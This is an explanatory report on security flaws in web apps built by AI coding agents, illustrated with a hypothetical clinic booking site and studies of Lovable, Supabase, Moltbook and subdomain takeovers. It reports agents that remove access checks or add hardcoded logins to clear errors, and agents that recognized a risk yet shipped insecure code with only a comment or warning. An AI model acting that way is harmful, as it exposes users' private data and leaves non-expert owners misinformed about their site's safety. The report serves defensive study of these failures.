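| User-dependent security | The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | A note to finish something later stayed a note | 50 | 90% |
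| Hallucination | The code relied on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | The written instructions asked for something unsafe | 9 | 100% |

(The 62% for hallucination follows from the other figures by subtraction.)

**Hidden security rules** account for more than half of the total. In the clinic's booking program, the code that shows a patient an appointment might look like this:

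```
app.get('/appointments/:id', async (req, res) => {
  const row = await db.getAppointment(req.params.id)
  res.json(row)
})
```

The first line sets up an address on the site that ends in an appointment number, the second fetches that appointment from the database, and the third sends it to the browser. A patient whose own booking is at `/appointments/1041` sees the right thing. If the same patient changes the number to 1042, the site shows a stranger's booking. The safe version needs two more checks:

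```
app.get('/appointments/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const row = await db.getAppointment(req.params.id)
  if (!row || row.patientId !== req.user.id) {
    return res.status(404).end()
  }
  res.json(row)
})
```

Now the visitor has to log in, and the program returns "not found" unless the appointment belongs to that visitor. Patients who only look at their own bookings can't tell the two versions apart.

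Models have learned some unstated rules much better than others. In Veracode's October test, 83.7% of answers avoided SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the program runs it. The standard remedy is to send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, and models usually do this. The pass rate for cross-site scripting was only 18%, up from 15% in July. In this flaw, the program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralizing it, so a script typed into the "reason for visit" field would run in the receptionist's browser. The pass rate for log injection, in which unfiltered text from a visitor ends up in the program's log, was 12.6%. Vonk attributes the difference to the kind of work involved. Cross-site scripting also has a standard remedy, and modern frameworks apply it by default, so more exposure to recent code helps models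 avoid the flaw. To prevent log injection, a model has to follow the visitor's text through the whole application.

(Vonk could not make the published figures add up. The four flaw types average about 50%, well short of the 62% headline, and Veracode does not explain the weighting.)

Veracode's four flaw types don't include access control, the biggest group of flaws in the audit of live applications, so neither average covers it. Access control probably resembles log injection more than SQL injection, because no standard function can determine that appointment 1042 belongs to someone else.

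**Demo-oriented design** means that the agent planned for a demonstration from the start. One application stored its users' access tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. A comment in the code described this as fine for a demo. Other cases included fixed demonstration keys and placeholder permission checks. At the clinic, the assistant might create a login with "admin" as both username and password so that the volunteer can look around.

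**Function-fix side effects** arise in the repair loop, when the user reports an error and the agent makes it go away. In one project that used Supabase, a hosted database service that also handles logins, the login kept failing, so the agent added a second login route that accepted a username and password written into the code. This let users in again, but it also let in anyone who read the public repository. Such repairs push settings toward looser access, as the clinic's phone calls about an empty calendar did.

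**Incomplete change propagation** also appears only after the first version. One agent added a check for a valid key to a new group of addresses, but 11 older ones kept working without it. If the clinic adds staff accounts in the third month, the new staff pages may get a proper login check while last month's page for exporting all appointments stays open. A new page can also lack a check that every older page has. Incomplete change propagation and function-fix side effects together account for 210 vulnerabilities, about 18% of the total, which arose while the agent was revising a project.

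**Forgotten obligations** are the rarest of the six larger modes and the most severe. In one application, the sign-in code looked up the visitor's email address and logged them in. A comment said that password verification would be added once the database had a password column, but it never was, and the site went live without it. Users who entered their email and password got in as they expected, but a wrong password would also have worked.

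**User-dependent security** leaves the user to take steps that a professional takes out of habit. One agent wrote a feature that saved copies of the database as files in the project folder, and relied on the user to tell Git, the program that records and publishes changes, to leave those files out. The user published everything, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

The two least common modes were invented functions and insecure instructions. One program called an encryption function that does not exist. The surrounding code caught the error and carried on, so the program stored its secrets without effective encryption. Deng and colleagues suspect such cases are rare because most invented functions crash the program, and the agent then corrects them. In one of the nine cases of insecure instructions, the project's instruction file contained an instruction for the agent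 to disguise an OpenAI key by shifting its letters and then publish it.

That last count is surely too low because, as the researchers explain, they could see an unsafe instruction only if somebody had written it into the project. People made most of their requests in chats that are not on GitHub, so some of the 658 "hidden" rules may be cases in which the user did ask for the unsafe version, for instance by telling the agent to let everyone in because the login was annoying. The two researchers' labels agreed well (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but both worked from the same incomplete record.

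### Running the same requests again

Deng and colleagues then tried to find out what would have prevented these flaws. They picked 70 of the vulnerabilities, from every mode except hallucination, and restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

The baseline was a short request in a non-expert's words to GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle model of its family. Seven other setups each changed one thing. With three attempts per setup, there were 1,680 runs in the current version of the study. (Andročec cites 360 runs, from an earlier version.)

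| Setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 of 210 (25.7%) |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 of 210 (11.0%) |
| Agent has a security-hardening skill, a file of reusable instructions | 25 of 210 (11.9%) |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 48 of 210 (22.9%) |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 50 of 210 (23.8%) |
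| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 of 210 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 of 210 (39.5%) |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 of 210 (45.7%) |

Each run checked for only one known flaw, so the baseline rate does not mean that a quarter of new features have a flaw. It also does not show that GPT-5.6 avoids three quarters of older models' mistakes, because agents vary between attempts. In 22% of the cases, three identical runs did not all end the same way. Flaws that arose partly by chance would often not recur even if the original model tried again.

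Comparisons between setups are more informative, since all of them faced the same 70 flaws. Adding the phrase "ready for production" more than halved the rate. It worked best on hidden security rules, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. Perhaps the phrase leads the model to treat unstated requirements as part of the job. Asking for well-structured code or a self-review changed the totals by only four to six runs out of 210, which could easily be chance.

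A detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate. Like the short requests, the detailed ones did not reveal which security rule was at stake. From the agents' logs, Deng and colleagues concluded that the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgment about security. A careful novice could easily run into this problem. If the volunteer asks another chatbot to turn the one-line request into a professional specification, the result may list the database tables, page addresses and data formats, and the agent may build only those.

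A stronger model helped only up to a point. Moving from Luna to Terra cut the rate by 14 points, but moving on to Sol made no difference. Veracode's tests show a similarly modest effect, with large models averaging 55% and small ones 51% in October. Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 sets a new code security record* reports results from the security company's own benchmark of coding agents on real-world tasks in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 87.2% for working code and 23.5% for secure code in the Cursor editor, compared with 61.5% and 20.1% in OpenAI's Codex. The software around the model affected whether the code worked much more than whether it was secure.

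No setup eliminated every flaw, and the repair loop remained the hardest problem to fix. Function-fix side effects appeared in 13 of 27 baseline runs and still appeared in 7 of 27 with each of the two best setups. In these cases the user has reported an error and wants it gone, and the quickest way to do that is often to remove the security check that raises it. Forgotten obligations occurred in 6 of 21 runs both with and without the hardening skill.

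### Risks that the agent recognized

The flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 runs. Deng and colleagues read the agents' logs for those runs and found that in 90 of them (20.7%) the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often adding a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. They call this the awareness–action gap.

The true share may be higher, because the model may have recognized the risk in some of the other 344 runs without mentioning it. The logs aren't enough to tell.

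Some of the live applications have the same gap, documented in their own code. The sign-in code that let everyone through had a comment describing exactly what was missing, and the Base64 "encryption" had a label calling it a demo. A professional code reviewer searches for such comments before a release. The volunteer at the clinic never opens the file, so a warning inside it doesn't help, and a recommendation at the end of a long chat summary may not help much more if the site already works.

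An agent can have sensible reasons not to fix a flaw. A proper password check needs a new database column and a decision about existing users, and an agent that makes such changes unasked can break things or do more than the user wanted. These are reasons to leave the feature offline until somebody decides what to do, but in these runs the agent finished the task with the flaw in place.

### A fixed paragraph of security requirements

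The phrase "ready for production" leaves the agent to work out what that involves. Andročec instead tested an explicit list of requirements, using 100 specifications that ranged from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several user roles. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, built each application twice, once from the specification alone and once after adding the same security paragraph to the end of each specification. This produced 400 complete applications, 386 of which passed a check that they would build and start. A fixed set of scanners examined the code of all 400 and probed the running applications that were reachable.

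The paragraph is a little over 90 words long. It requires OWASP's recommended practices, then lists specific measures, including safe database queries, strong password storage, cookie protection and keeping secrets out of the code.

The scanners reported about 20 findings per application without the paragraph and 13 or 14 with it. After adjustment for agent, programming language and task complexity, the rate ratio was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), a reduction of about a third. The two agents' results were indistinguishable in both conditions. The effect was somewhat weaker for the more complex applications (26% to 30% fewer findings, against about 40% for the simple ones), but Andročec does not consider that difference established.

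Most of the improvement was in security hygiene, with fewer missing security headers (instructions that a site sends to the browser), careless cookie settings, and error pages that reveal too much. High-severity findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54. The study doesn't measure how many of these an attacker could use, because nobody tried to exploit them.

The paragraph also had a side effect, which was that applications built with it declared about twice as many dependencies (packages of code that other people wrote). The mean rose from 3.2 to 6.3 for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex. More packages bring more published security warnings, and the high-severity ones rose from 198 to 344. As a result, total high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398, although the agents' own code had improved.

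Andročec traced the increase to a few of the agents' choices. All of the new warnings in the applications that used Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript on a server, came from three packages, one for storing passwords and two for working with a small database. These packages depend on older build tools with known flaws. Equivalent packages without the build tools exist, and the 12 applications that used only those had no high-severity warnings. The 67 applications that used at least one of the three packages averaged about five each. The agents chose their own packages, so this was not a controlled comparison, and 12 is a small number, but the difference suggests that naming the packages in the paragraph would remove most of the problem.

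For the clinic, the extra packages are probably less dangerous on launch day than you would expect from their number. Build tools mostly run during installation, so a patient who visits the finished site is unlikely to reach them. The larger concern is that each package will need updates for as long as the site runs, and the volunteer doesn't know the packages are there. A paragraph that reduces the flaws in the new code can therefore add to the debt that builds up later.

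Some of the added code had no purpose. Twenty of the Node.js specifications described applications with no users or accounts. In the 38 comparable pairs built from them, the version with the security paragraph included a package for logins or sessions in 36 pairs, and the plain version did in 17. The agents apparently treated "secure session cookies" as a feature to build even where there were no sessions to protect.

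No application got an equally long paragraph about something else, so the study can't separate the effect of the paragraph's content from that of its length. The agents also spent more time building when they got the paragraph, with Claude Code's median rising from 180 to 350 seconds, and some of the gain may come from this extra work.

### Where added instructions help less

Other experiments with security advice have had mixed results. On SusVibes, hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. Andročec suggests this is because SusVibes agents modify existing projects, where the basic choices about cookies, headers and logins are already in place, while the agents in the 400-application experiment made those choices themselves. The replays by Deng and colleagues only partly fit this explanation, since they also started from half-built projects and a few added words helped a great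 deal. Task difficulty may matter more. A SusVibes solution has to pass security tests on features that experienced developers had gotten wrong, whereas many flaws in the replays were basic omissions.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) tested another way to supply requirements, giving the model relevant ones from a security knowledge base before it built the 28 BaxBench backends. Without any reminder, 26 backends worked, and 17 of those withstood the attacks. With the requirements, 21 worked, and 18 of those withstood the attacks. The secure share of the working backends rose from 65% to 86%, but the number that were both working and secure rose by just one. In two further tests, in which an agent built the backends, the number both working and secure fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. With 28 backends per test, differences of one or two mean little,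 so the main effect here was that some insecure backends no longer worked.

That is arguably an improvement, because a broken site doesn't leak data. But it may not last, because a volunteer with a broken booking page will report the error to the agent, which will start repairing it under the conditions in which protections tend to disappear.

### Why a novice doesn't write the paragraph

Anyone can paste a paragraph into a chat, but the volunteer would first have to know that the site needed it. Each requirement in Andročec's paragraph is an answer to a particular attack, and the volunteer has not heard of the attacks:

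| Requirement in the paragraph | What could happen at the clinic without it |
|---|---|
| Parameterized database queries | A visitor types a command into the name field and reads the whole appointments table |
| Salted password hashing | Someone who copies the accounts table can recover patients' passwords |
| Protection against cross-site requests (CSRF) | A malicious website makes the receptionist's browser cancel appointments |
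| Access limited to a user's own records | A patient changes a number in the address and reads another booking |
| Secure session cookies | A thief copies the cookie that keeps the receptionist logged in |
| No internal errors shown to visitors | An error page gives an attacker details of the database |
| Secrets kept out of the code | A stranger finds the email key and sends messages as the clinic |

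Like an open port, a missing CSRF check causes no visible trouble, so ordinary use doesn't reveal these requirements. SusVibes leaves security out of its task descriptions on the grounds that vibe coders are typically unaware of such risks when they make a request. Deng and colleagues' audit found 658 violated rules that nobody had stated.

Even the shorter phrase is professional vocabulary. Developers use "production" to mean the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to the copy they test on. The clinic has only one copy. The volunteer may think that "make a website where patients can book" already implies that real patients will use it, and may see no reason to add that the site should be ready for them.

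A novice who finds such a paragraph online still has to judge which parts apply. A rule that users can act only on their own records suits the patients but not the receptionist, who needs to see everyone's appointments. The volunteer knows this but doesn't think of it as a security requirement, so the agent may apply the rule to everyone. The receptionist then finds the calendar empty, and the easiest fix is to delete the rule.

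## Publishing the service: open databases, reachable services and leaked secrets

The harm from deleting the rule depends on the site's design. If patients reach the database through the clinic's own server, the program on that server may still check who is asking. If each patient's browser queries the database directly, the rule was the only check, and anyone on the internet can read every booking once the site launches. Going live also exposes mistakes that did no harm while the site ran only on the volunteer's laptop, such as a database that accepts connections from anywhere or a password in a file that visitors can download.

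### A public key and the rule behind it

The public key that Supabase gives each project for use in browsers carries only the rights of an anonymous visitor, and the access rules on each table determine what those rights are. For the clinic, two statements in SQL, the language in which programs give instructions to a database, let patients see their own bookings and nobody else's:

```
alter table appointments enable row level security;

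create policy "Patients read their own bookings"
  on appointments for select
  to authenticated
  using ( (select auth.uid()) = patient_id );
```

The first statement turns on row-level security, after which the database returns no rows to visitors unless a policy permits it. The policy covers reading (`select`) by logged-in users (`authenticated`). The condition after `using` compares the user's ID, `auth.uid()`, with the patient number in each row. Without the first statement, PostgreSQL ignores the policy, and a stranger with the public key can read the whole table.

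A policy can also exist without protecting anything. In *CVE-2025-48757*, the advisory on the Lovable case, Palmer (2025) warns against the condition `using (true)`, which is true for every row. An assistant could easily have a reason to write it here, because the booking page has to read other people's appointments to show patients which times are taken. The page displays only the times, but row-level security applies to whole rows, so a policy that exposes the time also exposes the name and the reason for the visit. Palmer recommends keeping sensitive and harmless data in separate tables. The clinic could let everyone read a table that lists only the taken times.

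A policy that admits any logged-in user is little better if anyone can open an account, as the clinic's patients can.

### The Lovable sites of 2025

In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, looked at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Anyone could retrieve the email addresses of about 500 users from its database. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes a script that then visited the homepages of 1,645 sites in Lovable's public showcase and checked whether their databases released more data than the page needed. The databases behind 170 sites (10.3%) did. Some of the exposed endpoints returned data about users or transactions, and others returned keys for services such as Google Maps and Gemini.

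The script never logged in or went past the homepage, so it must have missed some open tables. But showcased sites are more likely than quick experiments to have users and a database, so the 10% figure doesn't carry over to every Lovable project. Palmer's employer stood to gain from the finding, but it got some independent confirmation in April, when an engineer at the software company Palantir publicly demonstrated the same weakness. The data included personal debts and home addresses.

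Lovable acknowledged Palmer's first email but did not reply further, and on April 24 it released a security scan for its users. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had any policy, so a table with `using (true)` would have passed. A month later, Palmer tested Linkable again. By then a Lovable employee was maintaining it, and its access rules seemed to work for logged-in users, but a request without a login still got past them. Palmer could add a new customer record marked as paid without paying. On the clinic's site, the same access would let a stranger create fake appointments or cancel existing ones.

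Palmer published the flaw on May 29. Lovable disputes the catalog entry, objecting that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the copy kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. But a customer story published by Supabase describes people who "never ask for a database". They describe an idea, and Lovable decides what the app needs, creates the project and builds the tables. The clinic's volunteer could hardly check a table without knowing that it exists. Lovable was more conciliatory in a public reply quoted in *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* by Superblocks, another competitor, saying that it had become much better at building secure apps but was "not yet where we want to be".

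### Two applications with thousands of users

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and chat, went viral in early 2026. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20000 emails* reports that Moltbook's founder wrote none of its code. The site stored its data in Supabase without row-level security, so the public key in every visitor's browser gave full access to the live database.

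*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how Wiz found a Moltbook database that outsiders could read and write to. The database held 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Anyone holding a token could act as the agent it belonged to, and outsiders could also have changed what was on the site. Moltbook closed the gap within hours of Wiz's report.

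The other case, from February 2026, involved a Lovable-built application with about 18,000 users, many of them at schools and universities. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* reports that a faulty login function blocked legitimate users and let in strangers, who could then read personal data, delete accounts and alter grades. Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, complained that Lovable had closed the first report without acting on it. Lovable's security chief, Igor Andriushchenko, replied that the company received a proper report only on February 26, acted within minutes, and leaves it to users to carry out its security recommendations.

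### Scans of thousands of sites

Individual cases don't show how common the problem is. The largest count for a single platform comes from Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm that worked with the German newspaper Handelsblatt. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), an article on a German news site for IT professionals, summarizes the firm's report. Crissy Field took 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with captures from December 2025 to September 2026. It then narrowed them down:

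| Group | Projects |
|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 |
| Of these, projects that store data in Supabase | 34,545 |
| Of these, sites that send database records to a visitor who hasn't logged in | 24,664 |
| Of these, sites whose records include email addresses | 7,403 |

*Grave problema de seguridad* (MovilZona, 2026) reports the third row as 24,664 apps with open databases, but that count would also include apps that are meant to send records to anyone who opens the page, such as a bakery's site that keeps its menu in a database. The last row is closer to a count of leaks, but some of the addresses are test data or contact details that the owner meant to publish, and Crissy Field says that the 7,403 are not a confirmed leak rate. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) gives about 4,000 leaking apps, which matches none of these rows.

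Some of the exposed data was clearly private. Crissy Field found more than 80,000 profiles from one forum, over 200,000 chat messages, more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. These are minimum figures because the researchers made only limited read requests and did not download whole databases. They also warn that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of Lovable apps. Crissy Field sells security reviews, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its caveats make its findings more credible.

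Lovable told Handelsblatt that the problem affects the whole industry. A scan by the security company UpGuard, which covered Supabase sites from any builder, gives this some support. According to Abbi Labs, which sells security checks for AI-built apps, UpGuard identified about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and used each site's public key to request a table named "users" from its database. UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, and 9,104 of those databases held personal data. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames applications made by AI coding agents, but a site's use of Supabase doesn't show who or what wrote it.

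People made this mistake before vibe coding existed. Willison (2024) recounts how researchers scanned applications built on Firebase, a Google service that also lets browsers query the database directly, and found about 124 million unprotected records across 900 applications, including 20 million passwords. Much of the risk therefore comes from the design, in which one set of rules is all that protects the data from the public. AI builders have given that design to people who have never heard of the rules.

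### Programs that answer the whole internet

The volunteer might instead save money by running the database on the rented server, next to the booking program. In that case it matters where the database listens. Every computer has a local address, 127.0.0.1, that only programs on the same machine can reach. A rented server also has a public address. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every address the machine has. (In the firewall file earlier, `0.0.0.0/0` stood for everyone who may connect. Here 0.0.0.0 stands for all the server's own addresses.)

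Agents often set up such a server with Docker Compose, a tool that starts several packaged programs from one text file. This part of the file starts the database:

```
services:
  database:
    image: postgres:17
    ports:
      - "5432:5432"
```

(A complete file would also set a password and a place to store the data.)

The `ports` entry connects port 5432 on the server to port 5432 inside the package. Because no address comes before the first number, Docker listens on every address, and the database accepts connections from the whole internet. With `"127.0.0.1:5432:5432"`, only programs on the server can connect. If the same file also starts the booking program, the volunteer can delete the entry, because Docker connects programs in one file over a private network. Patients can still book after either change.

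Many Linux servers use ufw, a simple firewall that runs on the server itself, but it doesn't protect against this mistake. Docker writes its own network rules, which take effect before ufw's, so ufw can list port 5432 as blocked while strangers are connecting to it. A firewall outside the machine, such as the AWS security group from the earlier example, still blocks the port. Without one, the only protection left is the database password, which may be "changeme", copied from a tutorial.

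The repair loop favors the open configuration here too. If the booking program can't reach the database, the agent sees an error, and making the database listen on all network interfaces is a quick way to clear it. The same applies to the admin pages that come with many programs, and to tools for running AI models at home. Ollama, one such tool, listens only on the local address by default, but owners change this for ordinary reasons, such as using the model from a phone.

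An entire application can be open in this way if it has no login. The security firm RedAccess came across many such applications while looking for AI tools that employees were using without their employers' approval. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several, including a shipping company's app that listed which vessels were due. Google and other search engines had indexed many of the apps, so people could stumble on them without hacking.

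Accounts of the 5,000 apps differ. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), which draws on a report in WIRED, describes them as having essentially no authentication. apd.cat's *Almost 40% of 5,000 AI apps from Lovable and Replit exposed* (2026) reports that almost 40% of them, or roughly 2,000, revealed sensitive information. Both can be right if all 5,000 lacked a login and about 2,000 of those also exposed sensitive data. These are small shares of the 380,000, about 1.3% and 0.5%, but that total must include many pages that their owners meant to be public.

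Ordinary security tools are poor at identifying unprotected apps, because a visitor who opens an unprotected page is doing nothing unusual. *No One Inside The Machine* (Lake, 2026), a study for the internet-scanning company Censys, describes unprotected vibe-coded AI apps for students and children that conventional threat detection does not yet pick up.

### Secrets in public places

The booking program needs the email key only when it sends a reminder. Agents usually store such keys in a settings file named `.env` on the server, and a small change can make a key public.

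Many AI-built sites use Vite, a tool that prepares code for the browser. Vite leaves most settings out of that code but includes those the page uses whose names begin with `VITE_`. A key named `EMAIL_KEY` therefore stays on the server, while a page that uses `VITE_EMAIL_KEY` sends the key to every visitor. If the agent writes the reminder feature into the page, the page may fail because it can't find `EMAIL_KEY`. Renaming it `VITE_EMAIL_KEY` fixes the error and the reminders go out, but every visitor can now get the key to the clinic's email account.

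The volunteer can also publish the key by putting the whole project folder on GitHub, including `.env`. Deleting the file afterward doesn't help much, because Git keeps earlier versions that anyone can look through. Erasing the history may not help either if somebody has already copied the key. The email service will keep accepting the key until someone cancels it there and issues a new one, so the leak can remain part of the clinic's security debt long after the file is deleted.

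Each Supabase project also has a second key, meant for servers, that skips row-level security entirely. If an agent puts that key in the browser's code, even carefully written policies no longer protect the clinic's data. Swapping the keys can look like a good fix when a policy is too strict and patients report an empty calendar, because the appointments appear at once.

Palmer's scan found open databases that exposed keys to other services, so a missing access rule on one table could let a stranger run up charges on the owner's accounts with those services. The advisory recommends keeping such keys out of any table that browsers can reach.

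The building platform itself can also leak secrets. In April 2026, a researcher reported on X that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other users' source code, database credentials, chat histories and customer data. SQ Magazine (2026) reports that Lovable confirmed a vulnerability, which mainly affected projects created before November 2025, and that the cause was a missing ownership check. The same flaw lets the patient with booking 1041 see a stranger's booking 1042. OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an entry in the organization's collection of AI incidents, reports that thousands of projects were affected.

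According to Borecraft (2026), Lovable first denied any breach and called the visibility of chats in public projects "intentional behavior". It then cited unclear documentation, and later said that it had reversed the change that made those chats readable. A volunteer who had pasted the email key into the chat, as novices naturally do when an assistant asks for it, could have leaked it even if the project's files contained no mistakes.

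### Why one scan finds 1% and an audit finds 91%

Deng and colleagues found an exploitable vulnerability in 91% of the live applications they audited. The outside scans give much lower figures, which also differ widely among themselves:

| Scan | What it examined | What it found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 showcased Lovable sites | 170 with inadequate access rules | 10.3% |
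| RedAccess, May 2026 | 380,000 public assets from four platforms | About 5,000 open apps | 1.3% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites that use Supabase | 16,326 readable databases | 5.4% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 7,403 that sent out email addresses | 21.4% |

KIberblick mentions an even higher rate from May 2026, when Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites and found nearly half of their Supabase databases open.

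Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their denominators. Crissy Field's 7,403 sites are 30% of those that sent out records, 21% of those on Supabase and under 5% of all the Lovable projects in the archive, most of which have no Supabase database to leave open. The audit covered only substantial applications, so simple pages did not lower its rate.

The numerators differ even more. Each scan looked for one kind of exposure that was visible to a stranger without a login. The audit counted any exploitable flaw, and its researchers had the source code. The clinic could have any of these flaws:

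| Flaw at the clinic | Outside scan like UpGuard's | Audit of the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read the users table | Finds it | Finds it if the access rules are in the project |
| Anyone can read the appointments table, but the users table is safe | May miss it | Finds it if the access rules are in the project |
| A logged-in patient can open another patient's booking | Misses it | Finds it |
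| A visitor's text in the "reason for visit" field runs as a script | Misses it | Finds it |
| Port 5432 opened through the provider's website | Misses it, though a port scan would find it | Misses it |

A site with only the third flaw would pass UpGuard's test and fail the audit's, and both results would be correct. Access-control flaws were the audit's largest group, and many of them appear only after somebody logs in. An outside scan therefore gives a minimum for the number of sites with serious problems. Its count of leaks can still be too high, because some of the readable data is public on purpose.

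For a novice deciding whether to put a clinic's patient names online, the audit is more relevant than the scans, because an attacker who wants that clinic's data can open an account like any patient. The scans are more useful for judging the risk from people who try thousands of sites and take whatever is open.

### What the platform does when nobody chooses

The clinic's volunteer made almost none of the decisions that led to these exposures. Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables created through its dashboard, as Palmer explained in the 2025 advisory, but tables created with SQL need a separate statement to turn it on. Agents generally write SQL, so the safe default did not cover their tables, and they had to add the statement for each one.

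Supabase has since tightened its defaults. According to Abbi Labs, from October 30, 2026, new tables are not available through the Data API, the interface that browsers use, until someone grants access. An agent that omits the access settings now gives the clinic an empty calendar, which the volunteer notices on the first day, instead of a working calendar that anyone can read.

The volunteer will then tell the agent that the calendar is empty, and the agent will grant access. How much the change helps depends on whether the agent also writes a sensible policy when it does, and nobody has measured this yet. UpGuard published its scan in September, and Crissy Field's captures end that month, so both describe the old default.

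Existing tables keep the access they had. If a clinic's site launched in September with an open database, that database is still open in December, even if every site created since is safe. Lovable's repair of its own platform was similarly limited. Borecraft reports that a March 2026 patch covered only projects created after November 2025, so older ones were still readable when the April report appeared.

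Visibility settings, like access rules, are biased toward openness, because the only people with a reason to complain are colleagues who can't open a private link. Researchers told Axios that some of the tools in the RedAccess study made apps public unless the user switched them to private.

Checks can also run by default. When a user publishes an app, Lovable now runs a quick scan that looks for missing access rules, among other things. A more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it from the security page, so the volunteer who just presses "publish" gets the quick one. Lovable warns that neither scan guarantees a secure app, and its documentation makes users responsible for ensuring that an app meets the security requirements of its purpose. For the clinic, those would be the requirements for medical data, which the volunteer has probably never looked up.

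## Retiring a service: dangling DNS records and forgotten resources

The clinic can also create an exposure by shutting down a service. If it deletes a website, the DNS record in its separate domain account stays in place and becomes a dangling record, one that points to a resource its owner has given up. If a stranger claims that resource, the record will send the clinic's visitors to the stranger.

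### How trial.clinic.example changes hands

Suppose that in March, before the real site opened, the volunteer wanted the staff to try out the booking page. The agent put a copy on Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that runs web programs for customers who don't want to manage a server. AWS lets customers choose a name there. The agent chose `clinic-trial`, and the copy got a long address that nobody would remember, so the agent told the volunteer to add this line in the clinic's domain account:

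```
trial.clinic.example.  3600  CNAME  clinic-trial.eu-central-1.elasticbeanstalk.com.
```

A CNAME record makes one name an alias of another. The record for booking.clinic.example is an A record, which points to a numeric address. The number 3600 is the time to live (TTL), which is how many seconds other computers may keep a copy of the record before looking it up again.

By June the real site is running and the trial copy still costs money every month, so the volunteer deletes the trial copy on the AWS website. Any other AWS customer can now take the name `clinic-trial`. The DNS record in the domain account costs nothing and remains. Anyone who opens trial.clinic.example now gets an error, but nobody at the clinic has a reason to open it.

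In September a stranger finds the record. According to AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight*, the company's incident team has seen attackers scanning for CNAME records that point to deleted resources. The stranger opens an AWS account, creates an Elastic Beanstalk site and names it `clinic-trial`. From then on, trial.clinic.example shows whatever the stranger puts there. This is called a subdomain takeover. The stranger didn't break into the clinic's accounts or exploit a flaw in AWS, and the clinic gets no notice of the change.

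### What the stranger gains

A patient who follows a link in an old email sees the clinic's name in the address bar and may well type personal details into a form on the page.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) studied thousands of real takeovers and found that 75% of the pages collected were there to manipulate search engines. Search engines tend to rank old, reputable domains higher, and their subdomains get some of the same advantage. Attackers therefore upload pages in bulk, on average about 31,800 per site, and earn money by sending visitors to other sites. About two-thirds of the content concerned gambling, and the study found almost no malware. Blocklists offered little protection, since security vendors had flagged only 135 of the hijacked names. *Dangling CNAMEs* (Rudgers, 2026) describes a recent campaign that took over university subdomains,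 including some at Berkeley and Columbia, through abandoned records.

A takeover can also expose logins on the real site. The booking site keeps the receptionist logged in with a cookie, which it may set for all of clinic.example instead of just booking.clinic.example, for instance so that one login works on several subdomains. If the receptionist then opens a page on trial.clinic.example, the browser sends the cookie there too, and the stranger can use it to enter the real calendar.

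Two common cookie settings give limited protection here. `HttpOnly` hides a cookie from scripts on the page, but Elastic Beanstalk gives the stranger a complete web server, which receives the cookie with the request. (If the trial had been static files in a storage bucket, the stranger would control only the files, and `HttpOnly` would still work.) `Secure` limits the cookie to encrypted connections, so the stranger first needs a certificate for the name.

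Someone who hijacks a name can easily get a certificate for it. A certificate lets a browser open an encrypted connection and check that the server controls the name in the address bar. Free issuers such as Let's Encrypt test this control automatically, often by asking the applicant to place a file on the site, which the hijacker can do because they run the site. Frieß and colleagues found valid certificates on 18.2% of the hijacked names.

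A study of the 10,000 most popular websites found that 65% would leak some cookies if an attacker controlled a subdomain, and 23% would leak login cookies. Evidence of actual theft is limited. With help from a threat-intelligence organization, the researchers found 83 stolen login cookies connected to three hijacked subdomains during the months of the takeovers, but some may have been stolen in other ways.

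Other kinds of dangling records can do more damage. An MX record specifies where other mail servers should deliver a domain's email. If the clinic drops an email provider but leaves the record in place, a stranger who claims the old mail host receives the clinic's password-reset messages. An NS record delegates a branch of the domain to a name server, and whoever controls that server can create any name in the branch.

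### Taking the site down in the right order

The volunteer deleted the trial site first because it was the part that cost money. AWS recommends the reverse order:

1. Delete the CNAME record for trial.clinic.example.
2. Wait until its TTL has passed, which takes an hour with a value of 3600.
3. Delete the hosted site.
4. Look up trial.clinic.example and confirm that it no longer leads anywhere.

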